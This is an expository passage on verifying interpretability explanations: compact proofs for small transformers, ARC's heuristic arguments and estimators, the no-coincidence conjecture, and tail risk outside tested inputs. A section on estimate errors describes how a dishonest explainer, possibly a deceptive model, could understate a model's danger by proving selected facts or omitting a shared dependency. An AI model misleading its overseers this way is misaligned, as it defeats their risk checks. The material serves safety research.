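Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP. On average, they were right on 99.92 percent of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

According to the explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4, so on the input (10, 40, 43, 7), 43 gets about 40 times as much attention as 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, through which the last number affects the output without passing through the head.

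The table compares proofs that use different amounts of this explanation. The bounds are averages over the 151 models, and the other figures are rounded to powers of 2.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Split the model into paths | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | $2^{14}$ |
| Use most of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
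| The same, without one bounding trick | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 | $2^{13}$ |

The second proof separates the head's contribution to the output from that of the direct path. The head's contribution is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions, so a mixture of numbers can't hurt the output more than the worst number in it would. The program therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on (10, 10, 43, 7), (40, 40, 43, 7) and the other simplified versions of (10, 40, 43, 7), the theorem guarantees that it is right on (10, 40, 43, 7) too. The program also assumes that the numbers are in the worst order, and it needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input.

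The proofs save more computation when inputs are longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The proof based on paths certified an average accuracy of 88.4 percent in under two minutes.

A bound of 0.953 on four numbers still leaves nearly 800,000 inputs uncertified. The models get almost all of these right, but the proof doesn't show that, and a rare input that triggers bad behaviour could be among them. The program works through inputs in groups, so it could at least list the groups it failed to certify, and researchers could then run the model on those.

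The third proof makes the groups much larger. Suppose the last number is 43 and the other three are at most 40. There are $41^3$, or 68,921, such inputs, and one check covers them all. The program finds the most attention that any number up to 40 could draw away from 43, and the most harmful output that copying any number up to 40 could produce. These two worst cases may come from different numbers, but the check combines them anyway. If the model would still answer 43, all 68,921 inputs count as correct; otherwise, they all count as wrong.

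The explainer has to propose the gap between the largest number and the rest, which is 3 in this example. Finding the smallest gap that works may take longer than running the model on every input, but the proof only has to contain the check, which is easier, just as checking a factorisation is easier than finding one. If the proposed gap is too small, the check fails and the certified accuracy falls. If it is larger than necessary, the program leaves out inputs it could have certified. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, relying on gaps left out about 6.9 percent of inputs because their largest numbers were too close together.

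### Worst-case ablation

Assuming the most harmful attention and the most harmful output is an example of worst-case ablation, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Resampling ablation measures the average damage from random replacements, whereas worst-case ablation assumes that an unexplained part takes the most damaging value. Errors that cancel on average, as they can in causal scrubbing, therefore can't raise the score under worst-case ablation.

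However, assuming the worst about each part separately can give a loose bound, because the worst cases may be incompatible. Suppose we want the minimum of $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. Let $f$ be $10y$ plus or minus 1, depending on $x$, and let $g$ be $-10y$ plus or minus 1, depending on $z$. The true minimum is −2. But $f$ alone can be as low as −1, when $y=0$, and $g$ alone can be as low as −11, when $y=1$. Adding these gives a valid lower bound of −12, but the sum could only reach it if $y$ were 0 and 1 at the same time.

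The bounding trick in the table, which Gross and colleagues call "mean+diff", reduces this waste without looping over every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. If $\bar f(y)$ is the average of $f$ over $x$, then

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)]\;\ge\;\min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y)+g(y,z)]+\min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)-\bar f(y)]$$

In the example, $\bar f(y)$ is $10y$, so each minimum on the right is −1 and the bound is −2, the exact answer. The trick works well when $f$ depends mainly on $y$, which is the sort of fact an explanation can provide. If $f$ actually depends heavily on $x$, the bound is still valid but may be worse than before. On the transformers, the trick raised the certified accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702.

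The last column of the table gives the unexplained dimensionality, which measures how much of the model a proof treats as a black box. It counts the separate numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the structure that the proof uses were exactly right. Without an explanation, this takes 64 logits for each of the $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ (about a billion) numbers. Splitting the model into paths reduces the count to about 16,000. The bound shows how well the assumed structure fits the model.

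Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the ones that used more of the explanation generally gave weaker bounds. Those proofs were also shorter, which can weaken the bounds even when the explanation is good. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and a shorter proof must use worst-case estimates for more of what is left out. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation better.

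### Small errors that compound

The main obstacle is that a proof must assume small unexplained errors combine in the worst possible way. If 100 parts of a network each add an independent error of +1 or −1, the total is typically around 10 in size, because most of the errors cancel. A worst-case bound has to allow for a total of 100 unless the proof can show why they cancel.

The problem appears even with one attention head. The head computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and multiplied what was left, which looked like noise. They asked how much this remainder could change one number's attention score relative to another's. The table gives their answers for one model.

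| How the program limits the error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them, then assume the worst | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7, so the real error is too small to make the head attend most to the wrong number. With a limit of 97, though, the program can't rule out that the head attends more to a number 13 below the largest than to the largest itself. When Gross and colleagues replaced the partial multiplication with worst-case assumptions at every step, the average certified accuracy for the same models fell from 0.675 to 0.316.

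More layers make this much worse. If a proof can show only that each layer at most triples an error, it must allow for an error 59,049 times as large after ten layers. The lower bound on accuracy is then likely to be 0, which is true of every model and therefore useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors stay small in a real network. Average-case estimates avoid the worst-case assumption, but they don't guarantee a bound.

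The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the project but doesn't expect the method to scale to large models. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, but considers the research a useful step towards alternatives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who favour compact proofs as a standard for explanations, call scaling these proofs to much larger models an open problem.

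### Proofs for modular addition

The transformers in the first experiment had no MLPs, which are harder to compress because they are not linear. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies an MLP in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had run this kind of MLP on every input and found what it computes, but not how.

Yip and colleagues found that the MLP's 512 neurons approximate integrals, much as one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes a rectangle. For the inputs $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the area is

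$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with 0 and $k$ is one of a few frequencies, all multiples of $2\pi/59$. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 59, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

This explanation lets a program calculate an upper limit on the approximation's error using only the widths of the rectangles and the steepest possible slope of the curve, without trying any inputs. In the main model, the limit was between 48 and 70 percent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3 to 5 percent.

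The limit is so loose because the program calculates it as if the curve were always at its steepest and errors never cancelled. Yip and colleagues know that the errors of neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but don't know how to calculate the effect with little computation. Their proof also covers only this step inside the MLP, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the whole model.

### Comparing rival explanations

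Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to examine a disagreement mentioned earlier, in which two research groups explained the same kind of model in contradictory ways. The model composes two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

The verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. It calculates the idealised network's margin, which is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the next best one. It then calculates an upper bound on how much the real network's margin could differ from this. If the idealised margin is 8 and the bound is 5, the real network must be right. If the bound is 9, the input counts as unproved. Mislabelling a neuron makes the idealised network a worse copy, so the bound rises and the verifier certifies fewer inputs.

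According to one of the two earlier explanations, each neuron treats certain blocks of permutations, called cosets, alike. Proofs based on it certified only 0 percent accuracy for all 100 networks. Wu and colleagues combined findings from both groups into a new explanation. Proofs based on this explanation certified at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

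For about half of the networks, proofs based on the new explanation also guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues looked more closely and found that many of these networks differed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it described. The failed proofs had therefore revealed that the researchers misunderstood these networks.

But an explanation can be true even when the proof built from it fails. The coset pattern was present in every network, but it left so much about the weights unspecified that the verifier had to rely on very pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pessimism may also have come from how they turned the explanation into a program, since there is no fixed procedure for doing that.

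Causal interventions had the opposite weakness, in that they could support a wrong explanation. A series of interventions had originally supported the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation couldn't be right, and the results still favored it. In this case, passing the interventions was weak evidence for the explanation, whereas a high bound from a short proof would have been strong evidence.

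### Circuits that provably match the model

Proofs can also support the more modest claim that a circuit behaves like the full network. The usual test compares their outputs on sampled inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that the outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image in a continuous region, such as all the images made by slightly changing the pixels of a given picture. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then run existing neural network verification software on it.

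On four image tasks, 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits found by sampling matched the network throughout the region. All the proved circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. On small colour photographs, for instance, they had an average of 19 parts instead of 16. Finding a proved circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, whereas sampling took less than a second.

Another version of the proof covers every value that the ablated parts could take on inputs in the region, whereas zero and mean ablation each test only one replacement value. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this stricter test, depending on the task and the method. Finding circuits that provably pass took up to 90 minutes on average.

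Hadad and colleagues also examined what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Suppose a network should output $x_2$, and a circuit uses XOR to combine three parts that compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The circuit is correct because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any single part breaks it, but removing both copies of $x_1$ together leaves a smaller circuit that works. They prove that if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, removing parts one at a time leads to a circuit that contains no smaller working circuit. They also give circumstances in which this condition holds for a combined guarantee covering inputs and ablated values.

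These results answer the objection that a circuit might match the network only on the sampled images. They don't show what the parts of the circuit do, and two quite different circuits could both have valid proofs. The guarantees also cover only the neighbourhoods of chosen images, while the proofs by Gross and colleagues cover every possible input. The networks were small, and current verification software can't handle the largest models.

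### When AI agents write the proofs

Compact proofs have taken experts a lot of work, even for very small networks. AI agents now write very long computer-checked proofs, so they could take over much of that work.

Proofs suit such agents because nobody has to trust the agent that wrote them. A proof checker can confirm the theorem, which holds whatever explanation the agent proposes. Gross had this use in mind before agents could do the work. In the slides for his talk *Compact Proofs* (Topos Institute, 2024), he asks whether people could build a trustworthy automated pipeline for explaining models if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow.

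Agents could also fill gaps in the existing proofs, some of which Gross and colleagues only outlined. Their theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and they left the effect of rounding for later work. Agents could also try many more than 102 proof strategies and keep those that give the best bounds for their length. These improvements would not settle whether high accuracy is the property people should want proved.

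Having an agent write a proof quickly doesn't shorten the computation that the proof requires. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible 20-token inputs. A proof about all of them has to handle enormous groups of inputs at once, which is possible only if the model has some structure that justifies the grouping.

Agents might find structure that people have missed. For example, a low-compute way to calculate how the errors cancel in the modular addition network would tighten the bound. But if the full calculation is the simplest explanation of why errors in a large model stay small, there is no compact proof to find.

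Another option is to fine-tune the network to match its interpretation. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cited a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on this method as a step towards scaling compact proofs. If fine-tuning shrinks the part of the network that the explanation leaves out, the proof has to make worst-case assumptions about less of the network. The guarantee would apply only to the fine-tuned network, so developers would have to use it instead of the original.

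## Heuristic arguments between proof and sampling

A proof about a deep network often guarantees nothing, because it has to allow for small errors combining in the worst way. The Alignment Research Center is therefore developing a looser test. An explanation still guides a calculation about the target model, but the result is a best guess instead of a bound. The calculation treats two quantities as independent unless someone has pointed out a connection between them.

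Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this rule the presumption of independence. A heuristic argument uses it to reach an estimate, and anyone can revise that estimate by pointing out a connection the argument missed.

### A shared bit

Take three random bits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each equal to 1 half the time. Let $A$ be true when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and let $B$ be true when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both 1. Each is true a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives

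$$P(A\text{ and }B)\approx\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$$

If an explainer points out that $A$ and $B$ share $x_1$, the estimate changes to 1/8, because both are true exactly when all three bits are 1.

Someone who knew only the two probabilities of 1/4 could prove only that the answer lies between 0 and 1/4. Sampling a few hundred random triples would be enough to tell 1/8 from 1/16, but it wouldn't reveal the shared bit.

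Mathematicians use the same reasoning on questions they can't settle by proof. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$, so presuming independence gives an estimate of about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of primes $x$ and $x+2$. Correcting for known connections, such as the fact that $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is, raises that estimate by about 30 percent. Without such corrections, the argument predicts just as many pairs of primes $x$ and $x+1$, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of the two numbers is always even.

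### Through a ReLU layer

One might want to estimate a neural network's average output over random inputs. One can do this by passing a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs.

The summary consists of cumulants. The cumulant $\kappa(X)$ is the mean of $X$, $\kappa(X,X)$ is its variance, and $\kappa(X,Y)$ is the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Since

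$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\kappa(X)\,\kappa(Y)+\kappa(X,Y)$$

presuming independence amounts to setting $\kappa(X,Y)$ to 0. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all 0.

Covariance propagation tracks the means $\mu$ and the table of variances and covariances $\Sigma$. For a layer with weights $W$ followed by ReLU, it works like this:

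1. Replace $\mu$ with $W\mu$ and $\Sigma$ with $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. This step is exact.
2. Treat the input to each neuron as a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and calculate its mean and variance after ReLU. The new mean is $\mu_i\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma_i)+\sigma_i\varphi(\mu_i/\sigma_i)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a point.
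3. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by $\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma_i)\,\Phi(\mu_j/\sigma_j)$, the product of their chances of being active. This is an approximation.

Mean propagation is cruder because it tracks only the means and one average variance, and it treats different neurons as independent. Cumulant propagation tracks higher-order cumulants as well as covariances.

A tiny network with a shared input shows the difference. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ now be independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, and let

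$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_3),\quad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$$

| What the estimate tracks | Estimated average of $y$ |
|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.47 |
| Covariances as well, by the steps above | 0.37 |
| The exact covariance and a fourth-order cumulant | 0.32 |
| True average | 0.28 |

$h_1$ and $h_2$ tend to rise together because they share an input, so their difference is smaller than mean propagation predicts. Much of the remaining error comes from treating that difference as normally distributed, even though it is exactly 0 a third of the time, when both neurons are inactive.

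A large network has too many statistics to track them all. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million covariances and more than 160 billion third-order cumulants. An explanation could help by listing the few that matter.

### What the estimate can get wrong

Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can presume that unexplained errors are independent and mostly cancel, so its estimate has no guarantee. It can even assign probability 1 to a false claim, such as the claim that infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers are both prime. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument account only for chance, not for the possibility that someone will notice a new connection.

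New information can also make an estimate worse. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each +1 or −1, and we know nothing more about them. The best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that $A=1$ raises the guess to 1, but if $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the old guess was closer.

A dishonest explainer can exploit this. If half of 100 such numbers are +1 and half are −1, an explainer that knows them all can prove only the +1s. The estimate becomes 50 although the true sum is 0, and every claim the explainer made is correct. Leaving out a single fact can also mislead. If a model did something dangerous whenever $A$ and $B$ from the first example were both true, an explainer could halve the estimated risk by not mentioning the shared bit. In a compact proof, the same omission could weaken the guarantee but not make it false.

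One defence is to let other explainers contribute. The estimator accepts a set of arguments, so a rival could supply the fifty −1s, provided it could find them. Christiano and colleagues also want a good argument $\pi$ for an estimate $\mu$ to survive whatever anyone adds to it:

$$\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\approx\mu\quad\text{for every set of arguments that includes }\pi$$

Here $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}$ is the estimator and $X$ is the quantity it estimates. This would protect a good argument from misleading additions, but it wouldn't help someone who had only the misleading arguments.

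### Conditions for a good estimator

Christiano and colleagues proposed six conditions for an estimator:

- It estimates a constant at its actual value.
- Its estimate for $aX+bY$ is $a$ times its estimate for $X$ plus $b$ times its estimate for $Y$.
- Any proof that $X\ge0$ has a counterpart among its arguments that keeps the estimate for $X$ from being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
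- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change them either.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, its estimate for $XY$ is the product of its estimates for $X$ and $Y$.

Simple estimators violate even these modest-looking requirements. For example, suppose an estimator always guesses the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. If $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more, it estimates each of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ at 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but the quantities always add up to 1.

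In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, and the conditions about irrelevant arguments and independence were informal. Their best attempt for logic circuits could track any correlations specified in an argument, but it often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### Matching random sampling

The six conditions don't specify how accurate an estimator should be. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set a target of being at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

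Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Averaging the outputs on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ takes 10,000 runs. In its first version, the matching sampling principle claimed that every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and every choice of weights has an explanation $\pi$ not much longer than the weights, such that

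$$\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

in about the time that sampling would take.

This version fails because $\pi$ can simply state the answer. If the average output is 0.42, the explanation "0.42" is short and perfectly accurate, and it explains nothing. ARC's repair is to give the network a second input $c$, the context, chosen at random and independently of the explanation. The requirement becomes

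$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

Each context defines a different question about the same network. With 100-bit contexts, there are $2^{100}$ questions, far too many for the explanation to list the answers. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts, because a particular context could contain a complicated program that an explanation of the network couldn't cover.

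The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", since otherwise sampling would qualify. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of the word. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from June 2026, offers the rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a heuristic argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs that the estimator tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for those 100 inputs and keep 0 as its estimate for all the others until an argument justified changing it.

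The Alignment Research Center uses a circuit with 100 input bits to illustrate why such a cautious method might keep up with sampling. A heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for the circuit's average output, but the true average is 0.49, a gap too large to be a coincidence over so many inputs. One possible reason is that parts of the circuit share inputs, as $A$ and $B$ did, in which case the explanation can list the shared inputs. Another is that only ten of the bits matter and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The explanation can then identify the ten bits, and the estimator can run the combinations.

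With more structure, the estimator could need far fewer runs than sampling. If a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling would need around $10^{18}$ runs to estimate the risk. Estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million runs in total.

People probably couldn't read these explanations. ARC expects $\pi$ to be in a formal language, and possibly as long and incomprehensible as the network's list of weights. An algorithm takes $\pi$ as input and returns a number, such as the probability of a catastrophic output. A fluent but false description therefore can't persuade anyone, but someone who wants to know why the model behaves as it does may learn nothing from an explanation that passes.

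### Explanations that can be found

Because an explanation is useless if nobody can find it, ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle adds an explaining algorithm that runs alongside training. Training turns a random seed $s$ into weights $T(s)$, and the explaining algorithm turns the same seed into an explanation $E(s)$ in a comparable amount of time. In the formula, $T(s)$ replaces $\theta$, $E(s)$ replaces $\pi$, and the averages now also cover the random seeds. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

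Another reason to watch the training is that it may reveal structure that can't feasibly be recovered from the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. If a network's structure were hidden this well in its weights, no feasible analysis of the finished network would uncover it, but an algorithm that followed the training could still record the structure as it formed.

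The estimator doesn't have to check the explanation, however. Suppose training tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can report the high average because it followed the search, but it has no short way to prove it, so the estimator has to rely on the report. ARC accepts this because the accuracy requirement covers the training and explaining algorithms together. Making the explanations checkable would multiply the time needed by the number of parameters.

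The "train and explain" version would make explanations trustworthy because of where they came from, which the other tests are meant to avoid. The guarantee wouldn't apply if a potentially deceptive language model wrote the explanation instead.

### Wide random networks

The clearest success so far is for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm takes the weights of a particular network and estimates its average output by cumulant propagation, without running the network.

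To reach a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ on a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and a squared error of order $1/n^2$ or smaller. It guarantees a gain only for sufficiently wide networks, so the researchers also ran experiments with ReLU networks.

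At width 256 with four hidden layers, the algorithm beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget. In some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps. With two hidden layers, the gain was around a factor of 1,000. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, because its error, unlike sampling's, grows with depth. Comparing FLOPs also somewhat overstates the algorithm's advantage, because the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling does, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges.

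The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to output 1 when its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities near 1 in 570,000, where that many samples would usually contain no examples of the event, its typical error was below 30 percent of the true value. It outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities were almost 100 times smaller than that. ARC hopes to use such estimates to train models to avoid dangerous events that never occurred in their training data.

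But the method depends on the weights being random. In a random network, high-order cumulants are mostly small enough to ignore, whereas training can make particular ones important. The result also doesn't test explanations, because random weights contain no learned structure and $\pi$ is empty. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) matched sampling on other problems, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula, but $\pi$ is empty there too.

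Progress on trained networks is much more limited. In 2025, ARC reported a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest trained model ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that a substantial effort to understand a model with 432 parameters failed. ARC is looking for outside help even with random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, starting with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers.

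A stronger form of the matching sampling principle now looks false. The squared error of sampling shrinks like $1/N$ after $N$ samples, so its sum over all $N$ is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite sum. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator consults its data, and makes the main version very likely false.

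ARC had hoped to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with the requirement of a finite total, giving AI systems a purely mathematical goal when they search for estimators. The requirement would have been an imperfect substitute even without the counterexample, since some refined sampling methods also meet it. The counterexample doesn't contradict the original principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small reason for doubt.

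### The no-coincidence conjecture

The programme assumes that surprising behaviour has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics should have a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs.

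Suppose a circuit turns 30 bits into 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we should expect about 1,000 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about 1 in $10^{445}$. Some circuits produce none for an obvious reason, such as flipping every bit, which turns the ten final zeros into ones.

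The conjecture is that there is a fast verifier $V$ that works for circuits of every size, on $3n$ bits with $n$ final zeros, and has two properties:

- For every circuit that never turns an input ending in $n$ zeros into an output ending in $n$ zeros, some reasonably short explanation makes $V$ accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no explanation makes $V$ accept.

This verifier would be complete but not fully sound. A 30-bit circuit that leaves the first ten bits alone and scrambles the other 20 with no discernible pattern has about a 37 percent chance of having the property by luck. $V$ must accept every circuit that has the property, and the untouched bits may be the only reason available, so $V$ will probably also accept many similar circuits that lack it. If a verifier were both complete and fully sound, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists consider false.

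ARC applies the same intuition to neural networks. A trained model predicts text far better than a random network, so something about its structure should explain why. If the conjecture were false for an important reason, ARC might lose confidence in its idea of an explanation and change its research direction.

An obvious objection is that some coincidences happen by chance. ARC's Jacob Hilton agrees, and proposes comparing how unlikely a coincidence is with how long it takes to describe. Ten bits can describe 1,024 possible coincidences. If each has a 1 percent probability, about ten of them should occur for no reason. The principle is meant for coincidences that are much less likely than the length of their descriptions would suggest.

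The conjecture could also be true without supporting the programme. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that a verifier might satisfy it using explanations that don't describe a circuit's structure in any natural sense. Even if every surprising network has a good explanation, finding it might take far more computation than training the network did. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, points readers to three critical posts by a former ARC researcher, David Matolcsi, one of them about finding explanations. In its June 2026 account, ARC concedes that it didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

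Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives it about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, because mathematicians and physicists have almost always eventually explained surprising results. He puts the chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself below 50 percent. People both found and explained most known mathematical phenomena by hand, so he hopes that gradient descent, which finds the behaviour of neural networks, can also find the explanations.

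Christiano considers the work worthwhile at these odds because he thinks there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

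## Behaviour outside the inputs that were tested

A heuristic argument estimates an average over random inputs, and most other tests of explanations also produce averages. A detection score averages over passages, interchange intervention accuracy over pairs of inputs, and recovered loss over a dataset. An explanation can therefore score well on the test distribution and be false on other inputs, and the score does not indicate which ones.

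### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a verifier tries an explanation on $n$ independent random inputs and finds no failures. If the explanation fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A test on $n$ inputs with no failures therefore shows with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. For $n=10{,}000$, that is 3 in 10,000. If the model then answers a billion queries, the explanation could be false for 300,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion would take about three billion test inputs with no failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour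 will occur.

A description that fails on 3 inputs in 10,000 has about a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 10,000 inputs without a single failure. This matters when there are many explanations to check, because about 50,000 out of a million such descriptions will pass.

All of this assumes that deployment inputs come from the test distribution. Suppose a description fails only on Portuguese medical notes, which make up one in a million test inputs. A test of 10,000 inputs has a 99 percent chance of containing none, but a hospital in Lisbon might send the model almost only such notes. If no input is more than $k$ times as likely in deployment as in the test, the limit on the failure rate rises to $3k/n$. With $k=100$ and 10,000 tests, that is 3 percent, or 30 million of the billion queries. The test gives no limit for inputs it could never have contained, and people who write jailbreaks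 look for such inputs.

### One neuron with several convincing meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning about describing a neuron from a single dataset. It examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among Quora questions, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs such as "Mad World". In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a wartime air battle. In novels, they described people pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who had seen only one of these datasets would have had a clear and convincing description of the neuron, but it would not have fit the other two.

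The researchers used four datasets with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two annotators read groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the groups for neurons but only 14 percent of the random groups. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in the activations showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82 percent of groups, so a clear pattern was no evidence that the network used that direction.

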